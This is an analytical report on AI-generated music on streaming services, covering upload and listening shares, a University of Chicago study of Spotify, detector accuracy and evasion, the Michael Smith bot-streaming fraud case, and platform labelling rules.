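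Labeling a song just "AI" can also mislead. The label is accurate enough for the song made from a one-line prompt, but it leaves out the musician's weeks of rewriting, cutting and singing. By Dutton's standard, the credits should list her contributions, such as "words, editing and chorus vocals", and credit the generator for the rest.

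## AI uploads, plays and royalties on Deezer and Spotify

Fully AI-generated tracks now make up about half of the new music uploaded to some streaming services, but probably less than 0.5% of what people choose to play. Musicians' income depends on plays, although record companies cite the uploads as evidence of harm.

### Ninety thousand AI tracks a day

Deezer has run an AI detector on its uploads since the start of 2025. Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* reports the company's counts for that year, and WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, adds the share for April. Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud* gives the figures for January 2026. Wendel reports that Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI tracks a day by October. The last column of the table shows the number of non-AI tracks these figures imply.

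| Month | AI tracks per day | Share of all new tracks | Other tracks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | not given | unknown |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | not given | unknown |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | about 90,000 |

AI uploads grew ninefold while the number of other tracks hardly changed. AI music has therefore added to what musicians were already releasing, and there is no sign in these figures that they have stopped releasing music. However, the "other" column includes any AI tracks that the detector missed, so human releases could have fallen slightly.

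Other services report similar shares. TechRadar quotes Oliver Schusser, the head of Apple Music, as saying that more than a third of what the service receives is "100% AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music* that AI tracks made up 43% of the music delivered to Tidal in the 90 days before 24 November 2026, and more than 60% on 6 November, the highest daily share so far.

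Nearly all of those 90 days came after Suno limited its subscribers' downloads on 3 September. The cap probably did not sharply reduce the supply of AI songs, since Tidal had its record day two months later. Some uploaders may still be working through songs they downloaded earlier, and others may have switched to generators without a cap. Tidal has not published a comparable figure for the summer, so the cap may have had a smaller effect.

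The American and European figures are a poor basis for guessing how much AI music Tencent's listeners hear. Tencent, a Chinese company, runs the second-largest streaming business in the world after Spotify.

### Genuine plays and bots

AI tracks account for only 1–3% of plays on Deezer, and most of those plays are automated. Deezer found that up to 85% of them were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Deezer excludes plays it detects as fraudulent from its royalty calculations.

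If 85% of plays of AI tracks are fraudulent, genuine plays of these tracks make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all plays on Deezer. The true share could be higher, because the company says "up to" 85%. It could also be lower, because Deezer may have missed some bot plays.

In November 2025, Deezer said AI tracks made up about 0.5% of plays and that up to 70% of those plays were fraudulent. That means at least about 0.15% of all plays were genuine plays of AI tracks. The later rise to 1–3% may consist largely of bot plays, with little or no growth in the number of people listening.

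Results are similar for Apple Music and Spotify. Apple's Schusser said in April 2026 that AI tracks accounted for less than 0.5% of listening, according to AppleInsider. In a letter the next month, Apple gave a looser figure of "significantly less than 1%" of plays, according to Music In Africa's *Apple Music outlines AI measures in industry letter*. The best estimate for Spotify, from Wu and colleagues, is that AI music received about 0.3% of payouts in each month from January to May 2026.

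| Service | AI share of new tracks | AI share of listening |
|---|---|---|
| Deezer | about half (October 2026) | 0.15–0.45% of plays, without detected fraud |
| Apple Music | over a third (April 2026) | under 0.5% of plays |
| Spotify | over 40% (November 2025) | about 0.3% of payouts |

The agreement between the Deezer and Spotify estimates is reassuring, but both rely on Deezer's detector and would share its errors. Apple built its own detector but has given only upper limits on AI's share of listening. Still, that share would have to be several times larger than any of these estimates for the average musician to lose even 2% of her streaming income.

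By Deezer's figures, fraudulent plays of AI tracks make up at most 2.6% of all plays (85% of 3%), while fraud of every kind makes up 8%. At least two-thirds of the fraud on Deezer therefore involves music that its detector does not classify as AI. If no one caught any of the fraud, it would cost musicians far more in royalties than genuine plays of AI songs do.

Wendel writes that the primary purpose of uploading AI tracks is evidently fraud. The 85% figure does not establish this, because it measures plays, not uploaders. Most people who upload AI music could be honest even if most of its plays are fake, since one person with a thousand bots can produce hundreds of thousands of plays in a day, while someone who releases a song for her friends may get a dozen.

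### How Wu and colleagues measured Spotify

Spotify does not say which of its tracks are AI-generated, so Wu and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, used Deezer's labels to identify them. They took a list of 256 million Spotify tracks that the activist group Anna's Archive had published in December 2025, removed duplicates, and searched Deezer for the 53 million tracks released since the start of 2024. Deezer had 40.7 million of them. If Deezer labelled an album as AI-generated, the researchers gave it the same label in the Spotify data.

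In a manual check of 1,000 matches, 99.6% were correct. Most of the unmatched tracks came from countries where Deezer is not available, such as India and Russia, so the results mainly describe music released in the West.

AI tracks rose from under 1% of weekly releases in January 2024 to 40% in the week of 3 November 2025. That week's releases comprised 202,046 AI tracks, 238,646 human tracks and 60,022 that Wu and colleagues could not classify. Excluding the unclassified tracks, the AI share was 46%. Deezer's own figure for that month was 34%. Part of the difference may come from the labels, because Deezer marks a whole album as AI if any track on it is, and Wu and colleagues counted every track on such an album as AI. None of the three acts they checked that are known for using AI, including Timbaland's, mixed human and AI tracks, but three is a small sample.

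Anna's Archive dated its list to July 2025, but that date is probably wrong, because the list evidently contains half a million tracks from one week in November. Wu and colleagues also could not count tracks that Spotify had already deleted, so the true number of AI uploads was higher.

#### The accounts behind the tracks

About 371,000 artist accounts had released at least one AI track. 266,000 had released only AI music, 69,000 released both AI and human music, and 36,000 had switched from human music to AI. Those who switched were fewer than three in every thousand human musicians. Most people who release AI songs appear to be newcomers, which fits the AI companies' claim that their products let people who could not make music before do so.

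It also fits mass production by some accounts. AI accounts released an average of five tracks a month, compared with one for human musicians, and the most varied 1% of AI accounts each worked in more than 12 genres. One account had over 60,000 AI tracks. Wu and colleagues classed anyone who released more than 30 tracks a month as a producer of "slop", meaning cheap material made in bulk. Only 2.7% of AI accounts were in this group, but by October 2025 they were releasing more AI tracks than all the others combined.

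A threshold of 30 tracks a month does not measure quality, and a prolific hobbyist could cross it, but it helps to explain the upload figures. A few thousand accounts can produce much of the total, so half of a service's new tracks can be AI-generated even if fewer than half of the people releasing music have turned to AI.

### Most AI tracks find no audience

Spotify doesn't publish play counts for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays, so Wu and colleagues classed those tracks as having negligible plays. For the rest, they counted the plays gained between January and May 2026.

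| Plays in five months | AI tracks | Human tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 92.7% | 67.5% |
| 1,000 or more | 4.7% | 10.5% |
| 100,000 or more | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 million or more | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Two-thirds of human tracks also had almost no listeners, so obscurity is normal on Spotify. AI music differs in how rarely it becomes very popular. A human track was about twice as likely as an AI track to gain 1,000 plays, ten times as likely to gain 100,000, and a hundred times as likely to gain 10 million. Such competition poses little threat to stars and a greater one to musicians whose songs get a few thousand plays.

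One reason may be that AI acts do not build a following. Wu and colleagues compared the songs artists released before their first hit with those they released after it. The typical later song's daily plays were 16 times higher than the typical earlier song's for human musicians, but only 5 times higher for AI acts. This resembles the result of the experiment in which people liked an AI song but were reluctant to explore the artist's other work.

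The comparison is less fair than it looks, because Wu and colleagues defined a hit as a song in the top 1% of its own category. A human song needs roughly 100,000 plays in five months to reach the top 1%, and an AI song needs far fewer. A smaller hit would bring fewer new listeners to an act's next song, whether the act is AI or human. Testing whether listeners treat AI acts differently would require comparing AI and human songs with the same number of plays.

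The researchers estimate that AI tracks earned about $13.4 million from Spotify in the five months. They had no royalty statements, so they multiplied AI's share of plays by Spotify's average monthly payout in 2025. This values a play in Norway the same as one in Indonesia, although Spotify calculates payouts separately for each country. If AI music is more popular in countries where subscriptions are cheap, the true sum is lower.

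Of the AI tracks that earned anything, 76.5% made less than $10, and 1,632 made more than $1,000. Average earnings across all of the roughly 9.5 million AI tracks on Spotify were about $1.40 per track. That is far more than the two cents it cost to make and distribute a song in bulk before Suno's cap, and still more than the 40 to 50 cents it costs now. However, nine in ten tracks earn nothing, and bulk producers' tracks become hits less than a third as often as other AI tracks. An uploader who can afford to release many tracks may still make a profit.

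A few of the bulk producers made hundreds of dollars a track while releasing only 30 to 50 tracks a month. Wu and colleagues found nothing these accounts had in common except that most were from outside the United States, but they suspect that some used bots. If so, part of the 0.3% is money Spotify paid for automated plays.

### One in ten new modest earners

The 0.3% figure is an average over all the music on Spotify, including decades of old songs and the work of current stars. A new musician does not compete equally with all of it. Wu and colleagues also counted new tracks that reached 6,000 plays a month, which they call hits, although that many plays earns only about $200 a year.

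In the latest month examined, AI accounts released 8,475 tracks that became modest earners, 1,772 of them from bulk producers. Human musicians released about 72,000 such tracks a month in late 2025. AI's share of new modest earners was therefore about 10.5%, or 35 times its share of payouts.

Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. Most payouts go to songs that are older than Suno or much more popular than any AI track. A musician whose new single gets 6,000 plays a month is in a part of the market where AI songs are already common. She depends on listeners who find her through playlists or recommendations and don't yet care who she is, and they are the easiest to lose to an AI track.

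How much human musicians have lost depends on how many AI songs replaced theirs. If every AI modest earner took the place of a human song that would otherwise have reached 6,000 plays, human musicians lost 10.5% of the 80,475 such songs they would have had that month. If people played the AI songs in addition to what they would have heard anyway, human musicians lost only the 0.3% that royalty dilution takes from everyone. Monthly counts of human modest earners since 2024 would help narrow this range. A steady fall as AI tracks multiplied would suggest that AI songs were replacing human ones, although more human releases competing for the same listeners could also cause a fall.

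The 10.5% is also approximate, because the human figure is an average over several months and bots may account for the plays of some AI tracks. But the share would fall to 0.3% only if nearly all of these tracks were played by bots.

An AI company could cite the same numbers as evidence that human musicians are holding up well. AI tracks made up 46% of the classified releases but only 10.5% of the modest earners, so a human release was about seven times as likely to become a modest earner. A newcomer with a human-made song still has much better odds, though she now competes with many more generated songs.

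### How detectors go wrong

All of these figures depend on software that recognises AI music by its sound. The method behind Deezer's detector breaks a recording into its frequencies and looks for small, inaudible peaks that music generators leave in the spectrum. Wu and colleagues tested an open version on 1,000 songs from Suno and Udio and 1,000 human ones. It identified 99.6% of the AI songs and wrongly flagged one human song in 1,000. The next best of the four methods they compared caught 68% at the same false alarm rate.

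One false alarm in 1,000 has little effect on a count of uploads, since it would add about 90 tracks a day to Deezer's 90,000. It matters more in a count of plays. If a service wrongly flagged as AI songs that drew one in every 1,000 human plays, it would add 0.1 percentage points to AI's measured share of listening, a large part of a figure like 0.3%. Wu and colleagues reduced this problem by looking for AI labels only on music released since 2024.

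A false alarm can harm a musician because Deezer removes flagged tracks from recommendations. Ninety mistakes a day would affect about 33,000 human tracks a year. The actual rate could be higher or lower, because the human songs in the test all dated from before 2021. The test therefore left out recent tracks by musicians who use AI to clean up a vocal or master a recording, and these seem the most likely to confuse a detector.

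Detectors also miss AI tracks, especially when an uploader tries to evade them. Wu and colleagues altered 20 Suno songs and uploaded them to Deezer. They compressed five as MP3s, changed the pitch of five, added reverb to five and passed five through another AI model. Only the pitch changes were audible. Deezer labelled none of the 20 songs as AI.

The researchers then retrained their own copy of the detector on altered songs, which restored its accuracy on them to 95% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary songs from 99% to 98%. If 98% accuracy meant wrongly flagging 2% of human music, Deezer would mislabel about 1,800 human tracks a day. A service that wants to catch more cheats therefore has to decide how many honest musicians it is willing to accuse. Retraining also protects only against alterations the developers anticipated.

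Deezer told Wu and colleagues that it had found little evidence of uploaders trying to fool the detector. However, Houghton (2026), in *Leaked Label Report Exposes Unlabeled AI Music on Streamers*, summarises a Guardian investigation and a leaked study by one of the three major record companies, which found AI tracks with millions of plays and no AI label on Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal. The same release could be labelled as AI on one service but not on another. The study rated Deezer the most consistent, and Deezer acknowledged that AI tracks can escape detection if uploaders use tools that remove the traces of AI.

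Some services detect AI tracks without labelling them, so a missing label does not always mean that detection failed. But missed tracks could badly distort the play figures. Popularity is so uneven that missing a few hundred successful AI songs would lower AI's measured share of plays more than missing a million that nobody hears. People with a popular AI song also have the most to lose from a label, and so the strongest reason to disguise the song.

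Songs from open models that Deezer misses are probably a smaller problem. Wu and colleagues made test songs with ACE-Step and DiffRhythm, another open system, and Deezer did not recognise them as AI-generated. The researchers then trained a detector for those two models, which flagged 0.4% of 10,000 recent tracks that Deezer had classed as human.

#### Distributors rarely notice

Distributors could stop AI tracks before they reach any streaming service. To test whether they do, Wu and colleagues invented AI acts and submitted eight fully AI-generated songs to each of 11 distributors in late 2025. Five of the distributors prohibited AI music at the time, but four of those five accepted all eight songs. Two of the four, CD Baby and OffStep, say that a person reviews every submission.

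The distributors rejected 15 of the 88 songs, without mentioning AI in any of the rejections. Only Amuse and Landr recognised any songs as AI-generated, ten in total, and both allow AI music. Human reviewers did no better than the listeners in blind tests, which is unsurprising because they hear each song once and have many others to review. Apple asks labels and distributors to declare which tracks are AI-generated. If uploaders do not disclose their use of AI and distributors cannot detect it, Apple has to rely on its own detector.

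### Michael Smith's bots

The US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024) accuses Smith, a musician from North Carolina, of running a scheme to make money from AI songs through fake streams on Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music from about 2017 to 2024. He allegedly bought hundreds of thousands of AI songs from a partner and had bots play them billions of times.

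Smith set out the method in an email to himself, which the trade site CMU (2024) describes from the indictment. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, and each ran 20 bots that logged in to the streaming services as if they were ordinary listeners in different places. Each bot played about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day.

At that rate, each bot starts a new song every two and a quarter minutes, 24 hours a day. Smith expected $1.2 million a year, according to Fortune (2024), which works out to half a cent per play.

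Smith needed so many songs because 661,440 daily plays of a single unknown song would have looked suspicious. Spread over 200,000 songs, that is about three plays a day for each, which looks normal on Spotify, where most music is obscure. The songs did not have to be good, because no person was going to listen to them. Smith began years before Suno existed, when AI songs were much worse, and their lower quality did not affect his income.

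Spotify's 1,000-play threshold, introduced in 2024, limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays across songs and still earn royalties. If a quarter of Smith's plays, about 60 million a year, had gone to Spotify and been spread evenly over 200,000 songs, each song would have had 300 plays and earned no recording royalty. He could still have collected by using 60,000 songs or fewer. With 60,000, each song would have needed just under three plays a day, which is still too few to be conspicuous.

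The scheme grew, and in one month of 2023 the bots produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). That month's daily average was four times the daily rate in the email. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that Smith used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time.

Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026) reports that a distributor flagged Michael Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to withdraw his releases. Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy". He was paid for another six years and collected $8,091,843.64 in total.

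That money came out of the royalty pools, so other musicians and songwriters paid for it without knowing. Smith took a little over $1 million a year, about 0.01% of the $11 billion that Spotify alone paid out in 2025, so a musician who earned $5,000 would have lost roughly 50 cents. No single victim had much reason to investigate such a small loss. The same is true of AI fraud in general, which is why musicians depend on the services to detect it.

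Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on 19 March 2026. On 6 October, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had asked for closer to four years, but Cooke reports in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026) that the industry was pleased because it wants stronger deterrents.

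AI was only one part of Smith's scheme, though the case is sometimes used as an example of AI taking musicians' income. He could have run his bots on recordings of rain, but AI gave him enough different tracks to hide the plays. In 2018 he needed a partner with an AI music company to get that many tracks, and music generators have since made them cheap. Bots are now harder to obtain than tracks, so services probably have a better chance of stopping fraud by looking for fake listeners than by looking for AI songs.

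### What people would have heard instead

Even a perfect count of genuine plays would not measure how many of them replaced plays of human music. Someone who plays an AI song might otherwise have put on a playlist of human pianists, or nothing at all.

Tidal's decision to remove AI tracks starting on 9 December 2026 may help show whether they displace human music. If people who listened to AI tracks play more human music after the removal, the AI tracks had been taking its place. Christmas listening would obscure a change of a fraction of a percent in Tidal's total plays of human music, so Tidal would have to follow subscribers who played AI tracks in November and compare them with similar subscribers who did not.

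A low share of plays also partly reflects what the services choose to recommend. Unlike Deezer, Spotify had not yet excluded AI tracks from its recommendations during the period Wu and colleagues studied. *Apple Music's Big AI Test* (Barmack, 2026) reports that Spotify has since said it will exclude artists it labels as AI.

Wu and colleagues mapped 33 million Spotify tracks and the 3.5 billion recommendations between them to see where the recommendations led. AI tracks made up 1.2% of the map, compared with 5.1% of the whole catalogue. Most music on Spotify is older than Suno, so a fairer comparison counts only tracks released in 2024 or later. Among those, AI tracks made up about 6% of the map and 18% of the catalogue.

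Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that listeners prefer human music, because Spotify recommends what it expects people to like. But Spotify learns what people like partly from what they play, and they are unlikely to play a song they never come across. A new AI track with no plays is rarely recommended, so it gets few plays. Unknown human musicians have the same problem, though they can at least bring listeners from their concerts. The researchers also started their map from songs on Spotify's official playlists, which probably favoured established artists.

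On the map, 84% of the human tracks led to no AI track, while nearly 40% of the recommendations from AI tracks led to other AI tracks. Similar genres explained little of this. The same people may be listening to many AI songs, or bots may be playing them one after another, leading Spotify's system to group them together.

Wu and colleagues then simulated 500,000 listeners who each started with a popular human song and followed 20 recommendations at random. Only 4.4% of them reached an AI track, but after one AI track the next was also AI 39% of the time. If each of those listeners came across AI music once and then left it, AI tracks would make up about 0.4% of all simulated plays, close to their actual share.

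The simulation also helps explain how AI music can reach many people with few plays. Someone who listened this way 30 times in a month would have about a 74% chance of hearing at least one AI track. Deezer found that 57% of new subscribers already had an AI track in their libraries, so many people may occasionally be hearing AI songs without choosing them or noticing.

If services recommended AI music as readily as human music, its share of plays could rise quickly. If recommendations and automatic playlists supplied a third of all plays, and a service filled a tenth of those with AI songs that listeners did not skip, AI's share would rise to more than 3%, ten times the present estimate. Blind tests suggest that many listeners would not skip them, at least when the songs are well chosen. Deezer could test this by recommending AI tracks to a small random group of users, though it would have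 to persuade subscribers who want less AI music to accept more of it temporarily.

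## AI acts that found listeners, and the rules that followed

More than nine in ten AI tracks on Spotify have almost no listeners, but since mid-2025 a few AI acts have attracted large audiences, and some have reached the charts. Streaming services and chart compilers responded with labels, filters and bans. Their rules differ on what counts as AI music, so one service may label an act that another does not.

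### Five acts and their audiences

The Velvet Sundown appeared on Spotify in June 2025 as a rock band with a 1970s sound. It had nearly a million listeners within a few weeks, according to *The Canary in the Coal Mine* (2025), a Duke University report on AI and cultural labour. The band had no human members. Its profile had an apparently AI-generated picture and a biography with an invented quotation from *Billboard*, the American music magazine. In July, after weeks of online speculation, its creators admitted using AI.

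Many early listeners came across the band without looking for it. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) reports that its songs appeared in Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist of suggestions, and on other people's playlists with hundreds of thousands of followers. Deezer had tagged the albums as AI-generated, but Spotify gave its users no such warning. News coverage then brought in people curious about the hoax.

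Spotify counts anyone who plays a single song as a listener, so a million listeners could mean as few as a million plays. At Wu and colleagues' rate, that would have earned the band about $2,800. *The Canary in the Coal Mine* contrasts the band's few weeks with the six months or more that a human artist often needs to see results on Spotify. But that compares one of the most successful AI acts with an ordinary human artist, and most AI acts never find an audience.

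Xania Monet's creator, the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, has been more open. She writes the lyrics and uses Suno to generate the music. After a bidding war in 2025, the record company Hallwood Media signed Monet for a reported $3 million. One of her songs, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", reached number 20 on *Billboard*'s Hot R&B Songs chart. It was also the first AI song on any of the magazine's radio charts, entering Adult R&B Airplay at number 30. Another, "Let Go, Let God", reached number 3 on Hot Gospel Songs.

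The radio chart measures what stations broadcast, so Monet's place on it shows that programmers were willing to play her, not that listeners asked for her. People who read about the record deal knew she was AI-generated, but radio listeners may not have. Hallwood would need more than a billion Spotify plays to earn back $3 million from recordings alone, so it was probably also counting on other income or on the future songwriting of Jones, who can own her lyrics even if nobody owns the tunes.

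Breaking Rust, a country act with a cowboy persona, reached number one on *Billboard*'s Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025 with "Walk My Walk". The act is credited to Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, about whom little is known. The chart counts only paid downloads, which few people still buy, so it does not support the headlines that called the song the top country song in America. About 3,000 downloads were enough for first place. At $1.29 each, they would cost under $4,000, so a promoter could buy the position. There is no evidence that Taylor did, and the act also had a large audience on Spotify. Nobody has established how many buyers knew that the cowboy was not a real person.

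The Swedish hit "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine") is stronger evidence that an AI song can become popular. In January 2026, the ballad, credited to a singer called Jacub, led Spotify's list of the most-played songs in Sweden. It had about 5 million plays within weeks, or one for every two people in the country, though some of the listeners lived elsewhere. Because the list counts plays, a few thousand purchases could not have put the song at the top. A Swedish journalist found that Jacub had no public life and traced the song to people at a Danish music company. The song's producers then said that they were experienced songwriters who had used AI as a tool. Most of the people who made it a hit could not have known that AI was involved when they first played it.

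Sienna Rose, a soul singer who became popular on Spotify in the same month, is probably AI-generated too. Between September and December 2025, her account released at least 45 songs and ten albums. She first appeared as a white redhead with singer-songwriter material, later as a brunette, and then as a Black R&B singer. When the R&B songs succeeded, the other two versions disappeared from most services. Whoever was behind the account seems to have tested three versions of the singer and kept the most successful one, a process that would take a record company years with three human singers.

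None of the five acts made up a large share of anyone's listening. Swedes played Jacub's ballad often enough to make it number one in the country, while a much smaller group bought "Walk My Walk". Only Monet's audience could easily have found out from the start that the singer was AI-generated, so the other four successes are little evidence of whether people will follow an act that is open about it.

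### Which songs and singers the rules cover

The table gives the main rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Where | What the rule covers | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden's official chart | Songs that are mainly AI-generated | They cannot enter the chart |
| Bandcamp | Music made wholly or substantially by AI | The site does not allow it |
| Deezer | Fully AI-generated tracks | A tag and no recommendations, with an optional search filter to follow |
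| Apple Music | Music made with AI | A "Made With AI" label |
| Spotify | Artists with a photorealistic AI-generated identity | An "AI Persona" badge and no recommendations by default |
| Tidal | Fully AI-generated tracks | Removal from 9 December |

IFPI Sweden, the record industry's trade body, left Jacub's song off the Swedish chart, which it compiles. The song stayed on Spotify, kept its place on Spotify's own list and kept earning royalties. *Billboard*, by contrast, let Monet and Breaking Rust chart.

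Bandcamp, a website where musicians sell directly to fans, went further in January 2026 by banning AI music and the use of AI to impersonate other artists. It asks users to report music that seems to rely heavily on AI. A ban suits Bandcamp better than it would suit Spotify, because people go to Bandcamp to support particular musicians and can reasonably expect them to be real people.

Deezer tags music as AI-generated based on what its detector finds in the audio. Wendel reports that by October 2026 Deezer had tagged more than 14 million albums and kept 42 million tracks out of its recommendations. A filter Deezer has promised will remove AI tracks, albums and the related artists from a user's search results, and the user can switch it off. Deezer still pays for genuine plays of these tracks. It says that removing them or refusing to pay for them would need careful consideration.

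Apple's label also concerns the music, but "made with AI" could describe a song generated from a one-line prompt or a band's song with a generated drum part. Paul (2026) notes in *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* that both Apple and Spotify first relied largely on artists and distributors to declare their use of AI.

Tidal has changed its policy on AI-generated music twice in a year. It first decided to tag music that was almost entirely AI-generated and stop paying for it. In November it decided to remove fully AI-generated tracks instead. It aims to delete 27 million tracks, according to iMusician's *Tidal Bans All Fully AI-Generated Music, Aims to Delete 27M Tracks*.

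#### Spotify's badge and Deezer's tag

Spotify announced the AI Persona badge on 11 August 2026 and began showing it in mid-September. An act can declare itself an AI persona, or Spotify's reviewers can apply the badge if the name and pictures on a profile seem to present a photorealistic person who does not exist. The reviewers started with artists above an undisclosed audience size. Artists they label can appeal.

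Spotify excludes acts with the badge from its automatic recommendations and the playlists its editors compile. Listeners can still search for these acts, and if they follow one, its songs can appear in their recommendations. Acts with the badge can still earn royalties.

Spotify states that the badge is "about the artist's public identity, not about how the music was made". If Jones dropped the name Xania Monet and released the same Suno songs under her own name, with photographs of herself, Deezer would still tag them because the audio would be the same. Spotify would have no reason to apply a badge, because a real person would be presenting the music, and it could keep recommending the songs. If a human soul band recorded its music in a studio with session singers but invented an AI-generated front woman for its profile, Spotify could badge the band and stop recommending it, while Deezer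 would find nothing to tag.

Deezer's rule is therefore closer to what most people mean by AI music, and Spotify's is closer to the complaint about The Velvet Sundown. But Spotify's rule has an important gap. An account that releases AI-generated piano music for studying, with a photograph of a lake, does not present a photorealistic person, so its creator may avoid the badge without doing anything dishonest. Yet quiet background music is where AI tracks can most easily replace human ones.

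The badge also leaves out some human-made music that misleads listeners about who made it. Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026) cites the journalist Liz Pelly's reporting on "ghost artists", whose cheaply licensed background music fills many Spotify playlists under invented names. One composer, Johan Röhr, has released music under more than 650 such names. His pseudonyms reveal no more about who made the music than Sienna Rose's photographs do, but Spotify gives the badge only to acts with an AI-generated face.

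These playlists made musicians suspect that Spotify would fill them with its own AI music to save on royalties. Sam Duboff, a Spotify marketing executive, denied this in September 2025, saying the company neither generates nor owns music. Excluding AI personas from playlists makes the suspicion less plausible, except for faceless background tracks.

Spotify's AI Credits let artists say whether they used AI for the vocals, the instruments or the production. The company promised not to rank tracks lower because of these disclosures, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ ‘spammy tracks’*. Duboff thought such credits would have made the news coverage of The Velvet Sundown very different. But the credits are voluntary, and the people behind the band, who had invented a quotation from *Billboard*, might not have filled them in.

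Spotify's badge gives acts even less reason to be honest. An act that admits to being an AI persona loses its recommendations at once, while one that says nothing keeps them unless a reviewer catches it, and then faces the same penalty. Admitting it only earns kinder wording, because the badge will say that the artist shared the information instead of saying that Spotify believes the identity may be AI-generated. Spotify could strengthen the incentive by making the penalty longer or harsher for acts that hide that they are AI personas.

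### The 75 million and the 50 million

Spotify has announced two figures that news reports often confuse, neither of which is a count of AI songs. In September 2025 it said it had removed more than 75 million "spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months. On 20 October 2026 it said it had kept more than 50 million "slop and spam" tracks out of recommendations, and again mentioned more than 75 million removals.

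EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) distinguishes Spotify's two figures most carefully. Spotify stopped recommending 50 million tracks in 2026, many of which are still on the service. It has also deleted 75 million tracks for serious or repeated violations of its rules, but in October it did not say when the deletions took place. It may have been repeating its earlier total or reporting another 75 million. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, dates the deletions to the last year, while McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, applies "the last year" to the 50 million.

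Other reports conflated spam with AI-generated music. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* (2026) reports that Spotify removed 75 million AI-generated tracks in 2025 alone, and the headline of Paul's article adds "AI-generated" to the company's phrase "slop or spam". Spotify's spam category includes duplicates of existing songs, uploads with misleading titles and tracks that run just over 30 seconds to collect a royalty, all of which people were uploading before Suno existed.

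Deezer's counts suggest that AI tracks were a minority of the 75 million tracks Spotify removed. Deezer was receiving 30,000 AI tracks a day in September 2025. Even at that rate for the whole year before Spotify's announcement, it would have received about 11 million, or 15% of the number Spotify removed.

This is only a rough guide. Deezer was receiving about 111,000 new tracks of all kinds a day in April 2025, or some 40 million a year, so Spotify deleted far more tracks than Deezer received. Many of the deleted tracks must have been older, or spam that never reached Deezer, and some of that spam may have been AI-generated. AI music could make up a larger share of the 50 million, because much more of it had arrived by 2026. Spotify has not disclosed the AI share of either number.

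In Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million "Spammy Tracks"* (2026), Spotify says it finds slop and spam by combining upload patterns, listeners' reactions, other companies' detection tools and other signals, because no single signal is enough. It had also applied the AI Persona badge to thousands of profiles. If that means 5,000, Spotify would have labelled about 2% of the 266,000 accounts that Wu and colleagues found had released only AI music. The low share matters less because most of the other accounts have hardly any listeners to mislead.

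### Should services keep AI acts away from listeners?

The best reason for Spotify's badge is honesty. Fans who follow an AI-generated singer, read about her life and look for concert dates are mistaken about something they care about, and Spotify says listeners have complained about this. A label is enough to correct the mistake. Keeping Monet out of recommendations as well needs a further reason, because suggesting one of her songs deceives nobody once listeners know she is AI-generated.

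Musicians have a stronger complaint when someone uses AI to take their work or their name. Chow (2026), in *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back*, reports that the British songwriter Benedict Cork posted part of an unfinished song on TikTok in February. Within days a stranger had used AI to complete it with a new verse and bridge, and had released it under another name. Cork got it removed. Another British singer, Ormella, found an AI song on her own Spotify profile just after she had released a live recording, and her fans asked whether it was her. The AI song's thousand plays on the first day were worth less than $3, but it also appeared on another singer's pages. Sony has asked for the removal of more than 135,000 AI songs that impersonate its artists.

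These cases justify rules against copying and impersonation more than rules against AI music. Cork wrote the tune and words that the stranger took, and he would have had the same complaint if a human band had recorded them. Ormella needed a way to stop strangers from adding songs to her profile. Spotify now has a tool for this, Artist Profile Protection, which lets artists approve releases first, and it plans to offer the tool to all artists by the end of 2026. The AI Persona badge would not have helped Ormella, because the fake song appeared under a real person's name. It might not have helped Cork either, because the copy of his song may not have come with a photorealistic face.

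Spam is also a problem of behaviour. Someone who uploads 5,000 tracks a month crowds the service whether she generated them or copied them from old records. A limit on mass uploads would stop her without affecting harmless uses, such as a man releasing one AI song for his daughter's birthday. The argument for targeting AI specifically is that it makes spam so easy to produce that services cannot keep up by judging each account's behaviour. But since a few thousand accounts release much of the AI music, a limit per account could reduce spam considerably, at least until spammers opened more accounts.

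The remaining argument is that services should protect human musicians from competition. It is most persuasive for recommendations, because Spotify has to prefer some music to the rest. A newcomer who depends on Discover Weekly loses a chance to be heard each time it suggests an AI track instead. Spotify says it wants to favour "authentic artists building careers in music". A bookshop may fill its window with local authors for a similar reason, and customers can still order other books.

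Recommendations on Spotify have more influence than a shop window, though, and mistakes can harm musicians. A system that relies on skips and track length could wrongly flag an experimental musician whose pieces many people skip, or a punk band with 35-second songs, as a spammer. A musician wrongly flagged on Deezer loses her recommendations, but on Tidal she could lose the whole track. If 1% of the 27 million tracks that Tidal plans to delete were made by humans, it would delete 270,000 human-made tracks. Services with harsher penalties should be more certain before they act and make appeals easier.

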